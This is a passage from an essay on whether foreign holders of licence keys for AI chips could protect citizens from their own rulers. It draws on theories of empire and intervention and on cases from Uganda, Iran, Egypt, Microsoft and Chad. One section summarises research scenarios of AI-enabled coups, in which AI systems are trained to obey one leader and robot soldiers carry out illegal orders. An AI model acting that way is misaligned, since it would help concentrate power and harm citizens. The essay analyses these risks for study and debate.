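Supporters of empire also said they were protecting people from bad rulers. John Stuart Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), argued that outsiders should generally not free a people from its own tyrant, because freedom that people have not won themselves seldom lasts. But he applied this rule only to an "equal community of nations, like Christian Europe". In a passage later reprinted as *On the Treatment of Barbarous Nations*, he wrote that international morality depends on reciprocity and that "barbarians will not reciprocate". He concluded that such nations would probably benefit from conquest and foreign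 rule.

Mill had worked for the East India Company for 35 years. British troops protected the ruler of Awadh, a kingdom in northern India, from rebellion, which gave him less reason to govern well. Mill thought this made Britain responsible for the misrule, and he defended Britain's annexation of the kingdom in 1856. A keyholder that signed licences for a dictator's computers would likewise share responsibility for what he did with them, which would give it a reason to demand more control.

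After the First World War, the League of Nations gave protective rule a legal form. The victors divided Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire among themselves as mandates. Article 22 of the League's Covenant described the inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and their well-being as "a sacred trust of civilisation". The governing powers had to suppress abuses such as the slave trade and report every year to a commission in Geneva. Britain and France divided Togoland, part of which is now in Ghana, under this system.

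The commission was a real but weak check. It questioned officials and published its criticism, which embarrassed governments. But it could not visit the territories, and inhabitants had to send their petitions through the government they were complaining about. In 1922 South African forces killed about a hundred people while crushing a revolt in what is now Namibia, partly by bombing from the air. Members of the commission criticised South Africa, but it kept the territory until 1990.

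Getachew describes how the League also supervised two of its own African members, Ethiopia and Liberia, more closely than it did European states. Slavery was the main reason given. Ethiopia did have slavery, and its victims needed help. But Italy also cited slavery to justify invading Ethiopia in 1935, and then used poison gas against Ethiopians.

A true accusation against a ruler can thus serve an outsider's ambitions, and those who profit from intervention should not decide when it is necessary. The mandates also suggest that publicity does little when nobody can remove the protector. None of this refutes the protection claim, however. Slavery was still wrong when Mussolini condemned it, and a democratic government today may have better motives than Britain had in 1920.

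The modern argument also differs from Mill's because he judged whole peoples by their supposed level of civilisation, whereas a keyholder could judge a government by how it uses its chips. That difference would matter much less if only chips in Africa, Asia and Latin America had the lock.

### When the ruler is the one who dominates

A dictator who can run a country's AI without anyone else's approval also dominates its citizens. They may speak and assemble freely this year, but they know he could start tracking them next year. Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights makes the will of the people the basis of government authority. This reflects popular sovereignty, the view that final authority belongs to the people rather than to whoever governs them. If this view is right, a dictator who calls a foreign key an insult to his nation has no authority to make that objection on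 its people's behalf.

Outsiders can sometimes tell what a country's people want. In December 2016 Gambians voted out Yahya Jammeh, who had ruled for 22 years, but he refused to step down. The winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath of office at the Gambian embassy in Senegal and asked for help. West African troops crossed the border, and Jammeh left two days later. If Jammeh's security services had depended on foreign-held keys, Barrow could have asked the keyholders to stop signing, and he would have had a better claim than Jammeh to speak for Gambians.

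Most dictators have not lost a fairly honest election that would show what the population wants, so a foreign keyholder usually has to guess, and different groups may want different things. Popular sovereignty denies the ruler the right to object on the people's behalf, but it does not give that right to a foreign committee.

Pettit gives less protection to states that oppress their citizens than to states that represent them. *The Domination of States* (Gädeke, 2016) quotes him as saying that treating an oppressive state's freedom from outside domination as an ideal "would be madness". Pettit has allowed that people may applaud some uses of dominating control over such a state, if these help the individuals who live there. But he holds that every people has a claim against outside domination, however its state is organised.

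Gädeke thinks Pettit concedes too much. She argues that anyone who dominates a state also dominates its people, because the people lose some of their collective power to set up a different government. She adds that domination is a continuing relationship, though defenders of such control treat it as a single act that a good result can make up for. A foreign actor that uses its veto to stop one crackdown still has the power to shut down hospitals under the next government.

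Defenders of a key could answer that the keyholder has less power than the ruler, because the ruler can direct the chips against people while the keyholder can only stop them. This argument is good when the chips do mostly police work, but much weaker when they also run hospitals and banks, because the threat to stop them can then influence almost anything the government does.

### Walzer and his critics on judging a regime

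A keyholder has to decide which governments are bad enough to lose their compute. The American philosopher Michael Walzer (1980), in *The Moral Standing of States*, argued that foreigners should usually presume a "fit" between a government and the community it rules, because they know too little about the country's history and loyalties to conclude otherwise. In his view, even when a government is illegitimate at home and its people have every right to rebel, foreign armies may still have no right to invade.

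Walzer allows three exceptions. Foreigners may help a nation fighting to break away from a larger state, and they may intervene in a civil war to counter another power's intervention. They may also act against a government that massacres or enslaves its people or, he added, expels very large numbers of them. He deliberately left out what he called "ordinary" oppression. By that standard, a keyholder could refuse to sign during a massacre, but probably not because the police used facial recognition on opposition voters. Such surveillance is a large part of what worries supporters of a key.

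His limits apply to war, however. In a footnote he says he does not mean to forbid every use of diplomatic and economic pressure, though he does rule out foreigners deciding a country's constitution. The political theorist Hedley Bull, quoted in London Review of Books' *Keeping out*, defined intervention more broadly as "dictatorial or coercive interference" in a state's jurisdiction by outside parties. Refusing to sign a licence is more than declining to help, since the country has already paid for the chips and needs help only because somebody built the lock into them. A refusal meant to change how the country is governed would fit Bull's definition fairly well.

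Walzer imagines that Sweden has a chemical that would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats if it were added to their water. He grants that the new regime would respect rights that a repressive Algerian one violated, but he is still certain that Sweden should not use the chemical, because Algerians would lose their own politics and religion. A foreign veto over compute would take away one of a ruler's tools without changing anyone's mind, and would leave Algerians to settle the rest.

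Walzer's account of revolution may even help supporters of a foreign veto. He says that rebels with clear majority support do not need foreign armies, only "that there be no help for the government". Licensing a computer for the secret police could count as such help, and refusing the licence would then leave the struggle to the people.

AI also weakens one of his reasons for trusting internal politics. He points out that soldiers and police officers come from families and villages, and will not fight for long unless the regime has some social support. A regime that replaced informers and guards with AI could survive with less support, so its survival would be weaker evidence to foreigners that it fitted the community.

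Walzer was defending an earlier book, *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), against four critics. One of them, David Luban, had argued in *Just War and Human Rights* (1980) that states owe a duty of non-intervention only to legitimate states. Luban replied to Walzer in *The Romance of the Nation State* that the idea of a united nation hides class conflict and repression. Fernando Tesón, in *The Liberal Case for Humanitarian Intervention*, similarly starts from the view that a major purpose of government is to secure human rights. On this view, a dictator's borders deserve little respect for their own sake, though the harm done by intervening must still be proportionate. Stopping a police computer might be proportionate, but stopping a whole national data centre probably would not be.

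Walzer asked who would make such calculations, and suggested that one day it might be "some set of global bureaucrats". Foreign keyholders would be close to that. Luban's argument that an oppressive government deserves no deference is stronger than Walzer's position, but giving anyone a permanent power to decide which governments are oppressive is still dangerous.

### Buchanan and Keohane on international bodies

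Perhaps the right kind of institution could legitimately hold such a veto. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) ask when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule. They argue that the consent of governments is not enough, because many governments abuse their citizens and have no legitimacy to pass on. Requiring every state's consent would also give "a legitimacy veto to tyrannies". Even a democracy's consent may count for little if the country is weak, because staying out of the World Trade Organization would be so damaging that joining is "hardly voluntary". A country that could not buy advanced chips without a lock would be in much the same position.

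They also reject the demand that such bodies be fully democratic, since no worldwide political community exists to vote for them. In its place they propose a standard with several parts:

- Democratic states that respect rights should keep giving their consent.
- The body should not persist in violating basic human rights, and it should provide benefits that no feasible alternative could match.
- Its conduct should follow its stated rules and goals.
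- It should give outsiders enough information to check its work and to challenge its aims and whom it answers to.

A keyholder would have trouble meeting several of these requirements. It would have to publicly justify refusing a licence, though its evidence might come from spies or from witnesses in danger. Buchanan and Keohane allow some secrecy, but they compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car dealer who won't let the buyer's mechanic look at the car. Keyholders might also favour friendly governments. Buchanan and Keohane cite Randall Stone's finding that the International Monetary Fund in the 1990s enforced its lending terms less strictly on countries with powerful patrons. A keyholder that stopped a hostile dictator's chips but kept signing licences for a friendly one would fail the requirement to follow its own rules.

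Giving the keys only to democracies would not solve this. Buchanan and Keohane warn that democratic governments tend to neglect foreigners, who cannot vote them out. Their proposal therefore relies on campaign groups, researchers and legislatures to watch the institution from outside.

Their standard may also be too lenient for a body that could halt a country's computers within three months. They ask less of international institutions than of states partly because such institutions "generally do not wield coercive power", but this body would have a great deal of it.

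### Four versions of the same key

Suppose a data centre in Accra can operate only if a foreign body renews its licence every three months. The body promises to refuse only if the government uses the chips against the population. This veto could have come about in four ways. None of the writers cited here discussed AI chips, so the verdicts apply their arguments to a new case.

| | A chip seller imposes the key | An elected government accepts it | A dictator accepts it | A treaty binds rich countries' compute equally |
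|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ypi | Wrong | Acceptable if the bargain was fair and the country has an equal say | Wrong, though good results might outweigh it | Acceptable if all members make the rules together |
| Pettit | Domination | Domination unless citizens can control the keyholder | The dictator has no claim, but the people do | Acceptable if rules limit every keyholder |
| Getachew's leaders | Unacceptable | Suspect if the country had no real choice | Unacceptable | Closest to what they wanted |
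| Walzer | Doubtful, except against massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion | Acceptable | Acceptable to other states, but rebels may reject it | Acceptable, with a risk of global tyranny |
| Luban | Acceptable only against an illegitimate regime | Acceptable | Acceptable if the harm is in proportion | Acceptable |
| Buchanan and Keohane | Illegitimate | Consent helps but is not enough | The signature adds nothing | The best candidate |

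A key held by the seller is the hardest to justify. A company that put locks in all its chips would impose terms on governments that had no part in writing them. Ypi's account fits this case best if the seller is carrying out a state's policy, because she defines colonialism as a relation between political communities. Pettit's account covers a company acting alone. Luban could defend using the key against a brutal regime, but the company would be selling the same locked chips to democracies.

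If Ghana's elected parliament accepts the key, Walzer has little reason to object, because Ghanaians have made the choice through their own politics. Ypi would ask whether Ghana had a real alternative, and Buchanan and Keohane would ask whether it can withdraw its consent later. Pettit is the hardest to satisfy because, for him, just as a person who freely signs a contract to become a slave still has a master, a parliament that freely accepts an uncontrolled keyholder still exposes its people to domination.

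The accounts disagree most about the dictator. He might accept the key to get cheaper chips, expecting the keyholders never to use their veto. Walzer would have foreigners treat the dictator's government as legitimate for most purposes, presumably including signing agreements. Ypi considers even "beneficial deals obtained through elite manipulation" colonial in how they set the rules. Buchanan and Keohane would ignore the signature and ask whether the institution was legitimate on other grounds, so for them the key could be justified even if the dictator had refused it.

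If popular sovereignty means that a dictator does not speak for the people when he refuses a foreign veto over compute, then he does not speak for them when he accepts one either. A later elected government should therefore be free to reject a veto he accepted.

A treaty that also bound American, European and Chinese compute would meet the strongest objection in Ypi's account, because every member would be subject to the others' control. It would also supply the reciprocity that Mill thought impossible outside his circle of equal nations. But the countries would still be unequal under equal rules. If the United States lost half its chips, it would still have far more than Ghana, and it could leave the treaty more easily. The leaders Getachew describes would probably have asked for chips as well as a vote. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024)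 offers a useful further check by asking how AI arrangements share out benefits and costs, whether poorer countries have a voice in standards, and whether they gain capacity of their own.

This version raises a worry that Walzer had about global government. He opposed moving political power to a global authority partly because, if that authority became brutal, there would be "no place left for political refuge". A buyer can at least escape a chip seller's key by finding another seller, but a treaty that covered all advanced compute would leave buyers with nowhere else to go if its keyholders turned bad.

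## The claim that foreign keyholders protect citizens from their rulers

However fair its terms, a foreign-held key is worth accepting only if it would actually restrain a ruler. The protection claim rests on four premises:

1. AI can do the work of the soldiers and officials whose refusal now restrains rulers.
2. A ruler can coerce anyone inside the country who holds a key.
3. Foreign keyholders are beyond the ruler's reach.
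4. Foreign keyholders would refuse to sign when a ruler was abusing the chips, and would keep signing the rest of the time.

The claim that foreign keyholders protect citizens from their rulers assumes that soldiers can no longer refuse orders. If they could, a country would have less need of a key. The claim also assumes that no domestic court could hold a key safely, since otherwise the country would not need foreigners to hold it. Finally, the foreign keyholder must not give in to the ruler or cut off hospitals by mistake, or it would do little to protect citizens.

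### Rulers who no longer need soldiers

On 31 January 2011, the Egyptian army announced that it would not use force against the huge crowds in central Cairo. President Hosni Mubarak resigned eleven days later. The most detailed argument that AI could let rulers avoid this kind of refusal is in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI.

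Forethought argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers for force, civil servants for administration and a large workforce for economic output. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate. AI systems that outperformed human experts could replace these people, and the systems' builders could train them to obey one person.

This could happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army under pressure from a rival state rushes to buy robot soldiers. The manufacturers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never specify which takes priority, so the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders. In another, a popular president fills the government with AI systems that put presidential instructions first. Officials resign in protest, but the courts allow it.

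A ruler could gain a lot from AI even without robots. AI in ministries and police stations could make surveillance, censorship and the targeting of opponents much easier, and strikes would lose much of their force if AI could do the strikers' work. Forethought says the full danger depends on AI far more capable than what existed in April 2025, so surveillance is probably the nearer threat. Still, Forethought thought AI that capable could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

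Mass surveillance is the threat that a foreign keyholder could do most to limit, because searching a whole city's camera footage takes a lot of computing, probably in a data centre. Drones and robots would carry their own small chips, and the existing proposals mostly exempt small systems. A keyholder who halted the data centre would still be unable to stop a drone that was already flying.

Forethought's remedies are mostly domestic. It recommends that legislatures build up technical expertise, that militaries buy AI from several suppliers, and that no single person be allowed to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to power, which partly supports the premise about coercion at home. But it thinks others would survive, such as terms of service enforced by the technology. Its analysis of remedies covers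 only democracies.

Forethought's argument also creates a problem for supporters of foreign keyholders. A successful coup in the country with the most advanced AI, currently the United States and possibly China later, could let the coup's leaders take control of the rest of the world. Those two countries are among the most likely keyholders. Someone in Accra who accepts this argument should therefore worry about a coup in Washington or Beijing at least as much as one in Ghana.

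A 2026 proposal for a collective off-switch comes closer to defending the whole protection claim. An international organisation would gather most of the world's advanced chips at a few remote sites and monitor how its members used AI. Separately, the member states would hold a switch that a minority of them, perhaps 30%, could use to shut down dangerous computing anywhere, including on chips that a defecting state had kept on its own territory.

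The proposal includes an economic version of the argument about soldiers. Democracies have treated their citizens fairly well partly because they needed citizens' labour, taxes and military service. Governments funded by oil need these less and are often less accountable to their citizens, and AI could put many more governments in that position. The proposal also explains how a switch could reach chips that a ruler physically controls. It gives much less attention to whether a domestic court could hold the switch, since its main aim is to stop states from racing to build dangerous AI.

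The plan relies on a voting threshold of 30 per cent to ensure good judgement. This is meant to be low enough that a ruler's allies cannot block action, and high enough that a few hostile states cannot abuse the switch. Poorer countries might gain from another part of the plan, which would share out computing partly by population and need. They would also have to accept that, in extreme cases, any member with the means could bomb a data centre.

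### Pressure on keyholders at home

Companies generally obey the government of the country they work in. Access Now, a digital rights group, reports that the British phone company Vodafone obeyed an order to shut down its Egyptian network less than two days after protests began in Egypt in January 2011. Vodafone said Egyptian law allowed the government to suspend phone services and left the company no choice but to obey, according to RCR Wireless' *Egypt restricts mobile operations*.

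Vodafone's *Law Enforcement Disclosure Report 2015* (2015), which covers 28 countries, says that refusing to comply with a country's laws "is not an option", because the government can take away the company's licence and may imprison its local staff. A local regulator or university that held a key would be at least as exposed to these threats, because its staff could not return to a home abroad.

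Uganda is a more recent example. President Yoweri Museveni, who has ruled since 1986, stood for a seventh term on 15 January 2026. Two days before the vote, the Uganda Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms, ordered every internet provider to cut off public access from six that evening. Providers that disobeyed risked fines and the suspension of their licences, according to *Uganda blocked social media following 2026 general election* (2026) by OONI, a project that measures internet censorship. The data OONI examined show almost all Ugandan traffic disappearing.

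Internet Society's *Internet access suspended during elections* (2026) notes that the commission had promised only a week earlier not to suspend internet access. The two largest providers, MTN and Airtel, complied even though doing so reportedly lost them more than $6 million in data revenue.

Courts sometimes resist governments better than companies do. In January 2019 Zimbabwe's High Court ruled that the minister who had ordered an internet shutdown had no legal power to do so, and the government restored service. The assumption that a ruler can coerce every possible domestic keyholder is therefore too strong. But a court holding a key would have to survive for years under a ruler who knew it held one, while Zimbabwe's judges had to defy the government for only a few days.

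None of these three phone companies was local. MTN is South African, and Airtel's parent company is Indian. Foreign ownership did not protect them, because the government could seize each company's masts, employees and licence. Whether a foreign keyholder can protect citizens from their rulers depends on how much it has to lose in the host state.

### Starlink in Uganda and Iran

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX, should have been much harder to coerce. Its customers need only a small dish, and at the end of 2025 it had no licence in Uganda and sold nothing there. Ugandans who used it had bought their dishes abroad.

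Reuters' *Uganda restricts imports of Starlink equipment weeks before election* (2025) reported the government's first move against Starlink, when the opposition already feared a blackout. On 1 January 2026 the regulator complained to Starlink about its terminals. Starlink replied the next day that it had already applied a new "service restriction tool" and that none of its terminals were now operating in Uganda. Alta Grove's *It took Uganda just 24 hours to switch off illegal Starlink terminals* (2026) quotes the reply, in which Starlink also said it was applying for a Ugandan licence.

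Museveni's main challenger, the popular singer turned politician Bobi Wine, publicly asked Musk to switch the service back on (allAfrica, *Uganda*, 2026), but Starlink stayed off.

SpaceX had a respectable legal defence for blocking its Ugandan users. It told the regulator that people had brought the dishes in illegally, according to Citizen Digital's *Starlink blocks Ugandan users after government's request* (2026), and without a licence it could hardly insist on providing a service. But the block removed a connection that the regulator could not easily cut itself, twelve days before the regulator cut the others.

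In Iran, SpaceX has done the opposite for more than three years. Iran also bans Starlink, and has complained to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio frequencies. The ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records ten meetings on the subject since March 2023. The agency's Radio Regulations Board has repeatedly urged Norway, which registered the satellite system, to have the terminals in Iran disabled.

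Norway at first relayed the company's view that checking the location of every terminal was not feasible. In November 2025, Norway argued that the rules did not explicitly require it to act. The board answered that Starlink had recently found and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. At the board's first meeting of 2026, the United States objected that the board was exceeding its mandate. The board disagreed, but noted that three years of discussion had brought no progress and acknowledged that it had no power to suspend the satellites' frequencies.

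Iranians benefited from this refusal. When their government shut down the internet in January 2026, some of its opponents used Starlink to send information abroad. Index on Censorship's *Starlink offers a glimmer of hope in the internet darkness* (2026) cites a spokesman for Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in London, who said it was receiving about 400 video clips a day, down from 12,000 before the shutdown. The clips still showed outsiders some of what was happening.

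A foreign company can defy a ruler for years. Iran and Uganda differ in that SpaceX wanted to do business in Uganda, while American sanctions leave it little to hope for in Iran. Washington also supported Starlink against Iran, which it treats as an enemy, whereas Uganda is a useful partner that sends troops to the African Union's mission in Somalia. A keyholder seems to be safe from a ruler's pressure only if it wants nothing from the ruler and its own government supports it. An international body would have no licence to lose, but its member states might still want troops, minerals or votes from the ruler.

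State House Uganda's *President Museveni Witnesses Signing Of Starlink Licence Agreement* (2026) describes the licence Uganda granted Starlink in May. Starlink must route its service through a gateway inside the country, register every device and keep an office with technical and legal staff. Museveni said he wanted to know "who the customers are". Most countries regulate phone companies in similar ways, but each of these conditions also gives the government leverage over Starlink that it did not have in January. A ruler could ask a foreign keyholder to open a local office for equally ordinary reasons, and could gain similar leverage by doing so.

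The telecoms cases are only partly comparable to a foreign-held key. Mubarak and Museveni wanted a service stopped, and a keyholder cannot keep one running, because a government can always cut the electricity to a data centre or the cables that connect it. A key would therefore not protect citizens from being cut off, which is a common kind of abuse. Apart from Starlink in Iran, the cases do show how readily outsiders give in to a ruler.

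### Huawei, Vodafone and Microsoft

A better test of whether foreigners would refuse to help with abuse is how foreign companies have behaved when security services used their technology. In August 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that employees of the Chinese company Huawei had helped the Ugandan and Zambian governments spy on opponents (extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Wall Street Journal claims Huawei Technologies staff helped Zambia & Uganda*). In 2018 six Ugandan intelligence officers spent days trying to break into Bobi Wine's WhatsApp and Skype accounts with spyware, and failed. According to the *Journal*'s account, as retold in *Huawei, Africa and the global reach of surveillance tech* (Woodhams 2019), they then turned to Huawei engineers who worked in the same offices at police headquarters, and the engineers helped them get in.

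Huawei denied the allegations and said it had neither the contracts nor the ability to do such work. Both governments also denied them, as South China Morning Post's *Huawei denies helping governments of Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents* reported. But The China Project's *Huawei helps African governments spy on opponents* (2019) points out that Zambia's ruling party had boasted on Facebook that police and "Chinese experts at Huawei" had tracked down bloggers who opposed the government. The party may have exaggerated, but its boast contradicts Huawei's denial.

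The *Journal* found no evidence of spying for Beijing. If its report is right, the engineers helped simply because a good customer asked, a failing that is probably more common than espionage. Choosing only Western keyholders would not avoid it, because Western companies also sell spyware in Africa, as Woodhams notes.

Besides shutting down its network in Egypt, Vodafone sent its customers text messages written by the government, according to *Vodafone* (Satter, 2011). One called on "honest and loyal men to confront the traitors and criminals". Vodafone said the authorities had used emergency powers and that it could not change the wording. It protested publicly only after nearly ten days and repeated questions from the Associated Press. It said its competitors had sent similar messages, including Etisalat, which is mostly owned by the government of the United Arab Emirates. The foreign phone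 company thus went along with the regime, even though the local army refused to act against the protesters.

Supporters of a foreign key can fairly reply that these companies were suppliers with customers to keep, and nobody had appointed them to protect anyone. A keyholder, by contrast, would have a duty to refuse and would earn nothing from signing. That difference would matter less if the keyholder were a government that wanted its own companies to win contracts in the host state.

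The supporters' best example is Microsoft. On 25 September 2025, it cut off an Israeli military unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services because the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls. Its president, Brad Smith, explained the decision to employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025). Microsoft's terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and a review had found evidence supporting parts of a *Guardian* article published seven weeks earlier.

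Microsoft learned what its customer was doing mainly from that article. Microsoft's reviewers did not open the unit's files, out of respect for the customer's privacy, and worked from the company's own financial records, emails and internal documents. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access. A keyholder would know even less, because it would not have a supplier's invoices or emails.

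Microsoft was also able to disable particular subscriptions without cutting off its other Israeli customers, because it ran the accounts and could tell them apart. A keyholder could do the same only if it knew which chips the unit used and the unit shared them with nobody else.

The unit may not have lost much. Intelligence sources told *The Guardian* that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, as CBS News reported. This supports the case for a key, because users could not avoid a cutoff by changing suppliers if every advanced chip needed the same keyholders' approval.

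But the people under surveillance were Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank, not Israeli citizens, so this is not an example of a foreign company protecting citizens from their own government. It does show that a supplier can act on human rights grounds against a military customer, even one from a friendly and profitable country. It is uncertain whether foreign keyholders would be willing to act. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, by the Institute for Human Rights and Business, notes that Microsoft acted only after outside journalists had exposed the surveillance.

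Microsoft finished its inquiry in June 2026 and promised, among other measures, to change how it oversees employees who hold security clearances from foreign governments (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Microsoft announces it will expand human rights governance and accountability measures*, 2026). This is a sensible precaution because such employees answer partly to another government. The Huawei engineers at police headquarters in Kampala were in a similar position, and a keyholder's local inspectors would be too.

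### Missed abuses and wrongful shutdowns

Keyholders can err by continuing to sign while a ruler abuses the chips, or by refusing when nothing is wrong. Uganda and Egypt show the risk of the first mistake, and Microsoft's suspension of services to the Indian refiner Nayara over European sanctions on Russia shows the risk of the second. The number of keyholders who must refuse to cause a shutdown determines which mistake is more likely.

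To illustrate the voting rule with invented numbers, suppose each foreign keyholder would independently refuse 80% of the time when a ruler was abusing the chips, and 5% of the time when nothing was wrong. In the earlier example with five keys, the chips stopped only if all three foreign holders refused. Under the 30% rule in a body of ten states, including the ruler's, any three of the other nine could stop them.

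| | All three foreign holders must refuse | Any three of nine can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a ruler who abuses the chips | 51% | Over 99% |
| Chance of a wrongful shutdown at one renewal | About 0.01% | 0.8% |
| Chance of at least one wrongful shutdown in ten years of quarterly renewals | 0.5% | 29% |

If the country's chips stop only when all three of three keyholders refuse, the hospitals keep running but about half the abuses are missed. Letting any three of nine keyholders stop the chips catches nearly every abuse, but creates roughly a two-in-seven chance that the chips will stop for no good reason at some point in the decade.

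A ruler's foreign friends affect the outcome more than mistakes do. If all three foreign holders must refuse, one dependable friend among them is enough to keep the ruler safe. Museveni would need only China or only the United States. Under the 30% rule he would need seven friends out of nine, so that rule is much better against a well-connected dictator, but it is also more dangerous for a small democracy that has annoyed three of its neighbours.

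Real keyholders would read the same news reports and follow their allies, so their mistakes would tend to coincide. Requiring all three to refuse would therefore protect hospitals less than the table suggests.

### Sovereignty as a cover for repression

Supporters of foreign keyholders suspect that many of the governments objecting to them want to act unchecked against their own citizens. Uganda's record makes this plausible. OONI found that the authorities blocked social media around the 2016 election and shut down the internet for five days around the 2021 and 2026 elections. After restoring access in January 2026, they blocked WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram and X.

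The regulator defended the 2026 shutdown as a way to limit misinformation and electoral fraud, not by appealing to sovereignty. The language of sovereignty appeared in May, when a senior official said Starlink's licence would safeguard "national interests". Whatever reasons officials give, a national gateway and a register of users, both standard aims of digital sovereignty, make it easier for a government to watch its critics and cut them off.

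The shutdown order also contained an "exclusion list" that kept hospitals, banks and government systems connected. Uganda's government could cut off the public and keep the state running because it knew which network served whom. A foreign keyholder would need equally good information to cut off the police without cutting off everyone else.

Jani's research in Kenya supports a different criticism of sovereignty policies, that they can disguise dependence on foreigners. Kenya presents its training programmes in AI and cybersecurity as a step towards independence, but they bring global technology companies into public institutions and prepare workers mostly for lower-value jobs. Chinese companies build much of the infrastructure, and American ones control most of the software and platforms. These findings are not evidence of repression, but they suggest that a government can have enough control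 to silence its citizens and still have too little to be independent. Uganda, similarly, could shut down its phone networks in an evening but had to write to an American company about Starlink.

Critics of foreign control reply that a ruler's abuses do not give outsiders the right to take over. A Ugandan can consistently condemn the shutdown and reject a foreign keyholder. In Human Rights Watch's *Uganda blanket internet shutdown violates rights* (2026), the researcher Tomiwa Ilori based the case against the shutdown on Uganda's constitution as well as its international obligations. On the critics' view, the abuse gives Ugandans a claim against Museveni, but giving power to Washington or Beijing needs a further justification. Popular sovereignty does not justify it, since that principle places authority with Ugandans.

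The critics can also argue that the companies' record is a poor reason for Ugandans to give foreigners more control. A British company sent out Mubarak's messages, an American one cut off Museveni's opponents at his request, and Chinese engineers reportedly helped to read those opponents' messages.

Supporters answer that an appeal to the constitution did not bring the internet back. The regulator restored it after the vote, when it chose to. They would add that these companies failed because they depended on the ruler, and that a well-designed keyholder would not. This is a fair answer about institutions that do not yet exist, but the critics have the stronger argument about any keyholder that resembles the companies and governments now in that role. The critics, however, have little to offer people whose courts have already given in to the ruler.

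### What citizens want

Both sides speak for citizens they have rarely consulted. In his 2026 appeal to Musk, Wine wanted a foreign company to defy his government so that Ugandans could communicate during an election. His appeal is some evidence of citizens' views, because official results gave Wine about 35% of the vote in 2021.

But Wine was asking Musk to keep a service running for citizens, and he might still not want foreigners to be able to switch off the computers in Uganda's ministries and hospitals. He is also just one politician with an obvious interest in the matter, and Museveni's supporters might well disagree.

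Foreign help can also harm the people it is meant to protect. According to the *Journal*, Ugandan intelligence sought access to Wine's messages just after he returned from Washington with American backing for his movement. If the United States also held a key to Uganda's chips, the Ugandan government would find it easier to call him a foreign agent, and some voters would believe it.

For a survey to be useful, pollsters would have to name the keyholder, since Ugandans might trust the African Union but not the United States, or the reverse. They would also have to explain that stopping the police's computers could stop a hospital's. Nobody appears to have asked a national sample anything this specific. General questions about democracy or human rights are a poor substitute, because a person can care deeply about both and still oppose foreign involvement.

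Even a good survey would be least reliable where its results mattered most, because people who think the government is reading their messages may not tell an interviewer that they would like outsiders to be able to stop it.

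## How foreign controls on governments worked in Chad, Guatemala and Afghanistan

Nobody has yet run AI chips under a shared key, but outsiders have controlled other things that governments depend on, saying they did so to protect citizens from their rulers. In Chad the World Bank controlled oil money, in Guatemala a UN-backed commission investigated officials, and in Afghanistan the United States froze the central bank's reserves. These cases show how rulers and their would-be supervisors behaved once they disagreed, but three well-known cases are not enough to estimate a success rate.

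### Chad's oil money in a London account

In the late 1990s Chad was one of the world's poorest countries, and a group of companies led by ExxonMobil wanted to pump its oil through a pipeline across Cameroon. The companies and their banks would go ahead only with a development bank as a partner. The World Bank agreed, and hoped to keep the oil income from feeding corruption and war.

Chad's parliament passed a law in 1999 that set in advance how the country's oil income would be divided. The oil companies would pay Chad's royalties and dividends into an escrow account in London. A tenth would go into a fund for future generations. Most of the rest had to pay for "priority sectors" such as health, education and roads, and 5% of royalties went to the region that produced the oil. A nine-member Chadian committee, including four members from civil society, reviewed the spending.

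Chad had formally given its full consent to the law, and President Idriss Déby repeatedly endorsed it in public. But World Bank staff and consultants had largely designed it, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank Group Program of Support for the Chad-Cameroon Petroleum Development* (2009). One person the evaluators interviewed called Chad's ownership of the plan "a ventriloquist act". The evaluators used project records, about 100 interviews and visits to both countries. They work for the World Bank Group, so their criticisms of it are more persuasive than their praise.

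Local campaigners had wanted to delay the oil project until Chad was better governed. The Bretton Woods Project's *Chad-Cameroon oil and poverty reduction don't mix* (2003) warned, months before the first exports, that the oil project's monitors either were ineffective or had no power to bind the World Bank or Exxon.

The oil began to flow in October 2003, and its price averaged about $65 a barrel over the next four years, compared with a forecast of $15. By the end of 2008 Chad had earned almost $4.4 billion, 17 times the forecast. The World Bank's loans had mattered a great deal to Déby when he signed, but they were now small compared with the oil revenue.

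In 2005 Déby's government, which also faced a growing rebellion, asked to loosen the law. The World Bank urged it to wait. On 29 December parliament abolished the fund for future generations and added security to the priority sectors. The government later said that parliament had acted for civil society groups that opposed the fund, but the evaluators found that its own letters from that year did not support this.

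Parliaments may normally change their own laws, and a freely elected one could reasonably have chosen to spend money on clinics rather than save it. But Chad's parliament offered little check on Déby, who had just removed presidential term limits through a referendum that the opposition boycotted.

A week later the World Bank suspended its lending and froze the government's withdrawals from the London account. Activists who had opposed the foreign-backed pipeline from the start largely supported the freeze, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Bank freezes pipeline funds to Chad* (2006), though they also held the World Bank responsible for the project's social and environmental damage.

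Déby's government got around the freeze by asking the oil companies to stop paying into the account for a time, and the World Bank gave the companies a waiver. In April 2006, as rebels attacked the capital, Chad threatened to shut off the oil. Another interviewee told the evaluators that the "revenue lockbox turned out to be made of tissue paper". The World Bank released part of the money that spring, and in July it accepted a new promise from Chad to spend 70% of its whole budget on priority sectors.

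Chad spent about 58% on them in 2007, mainly because military spending rose sharply. In August 2008 the World Bank asked for its money back, and Chad repaid the outstanding $65.7 million on 5 September. That was about two weeks of the year's oil income, so Chad could easily afford to end the Bank's supervision.

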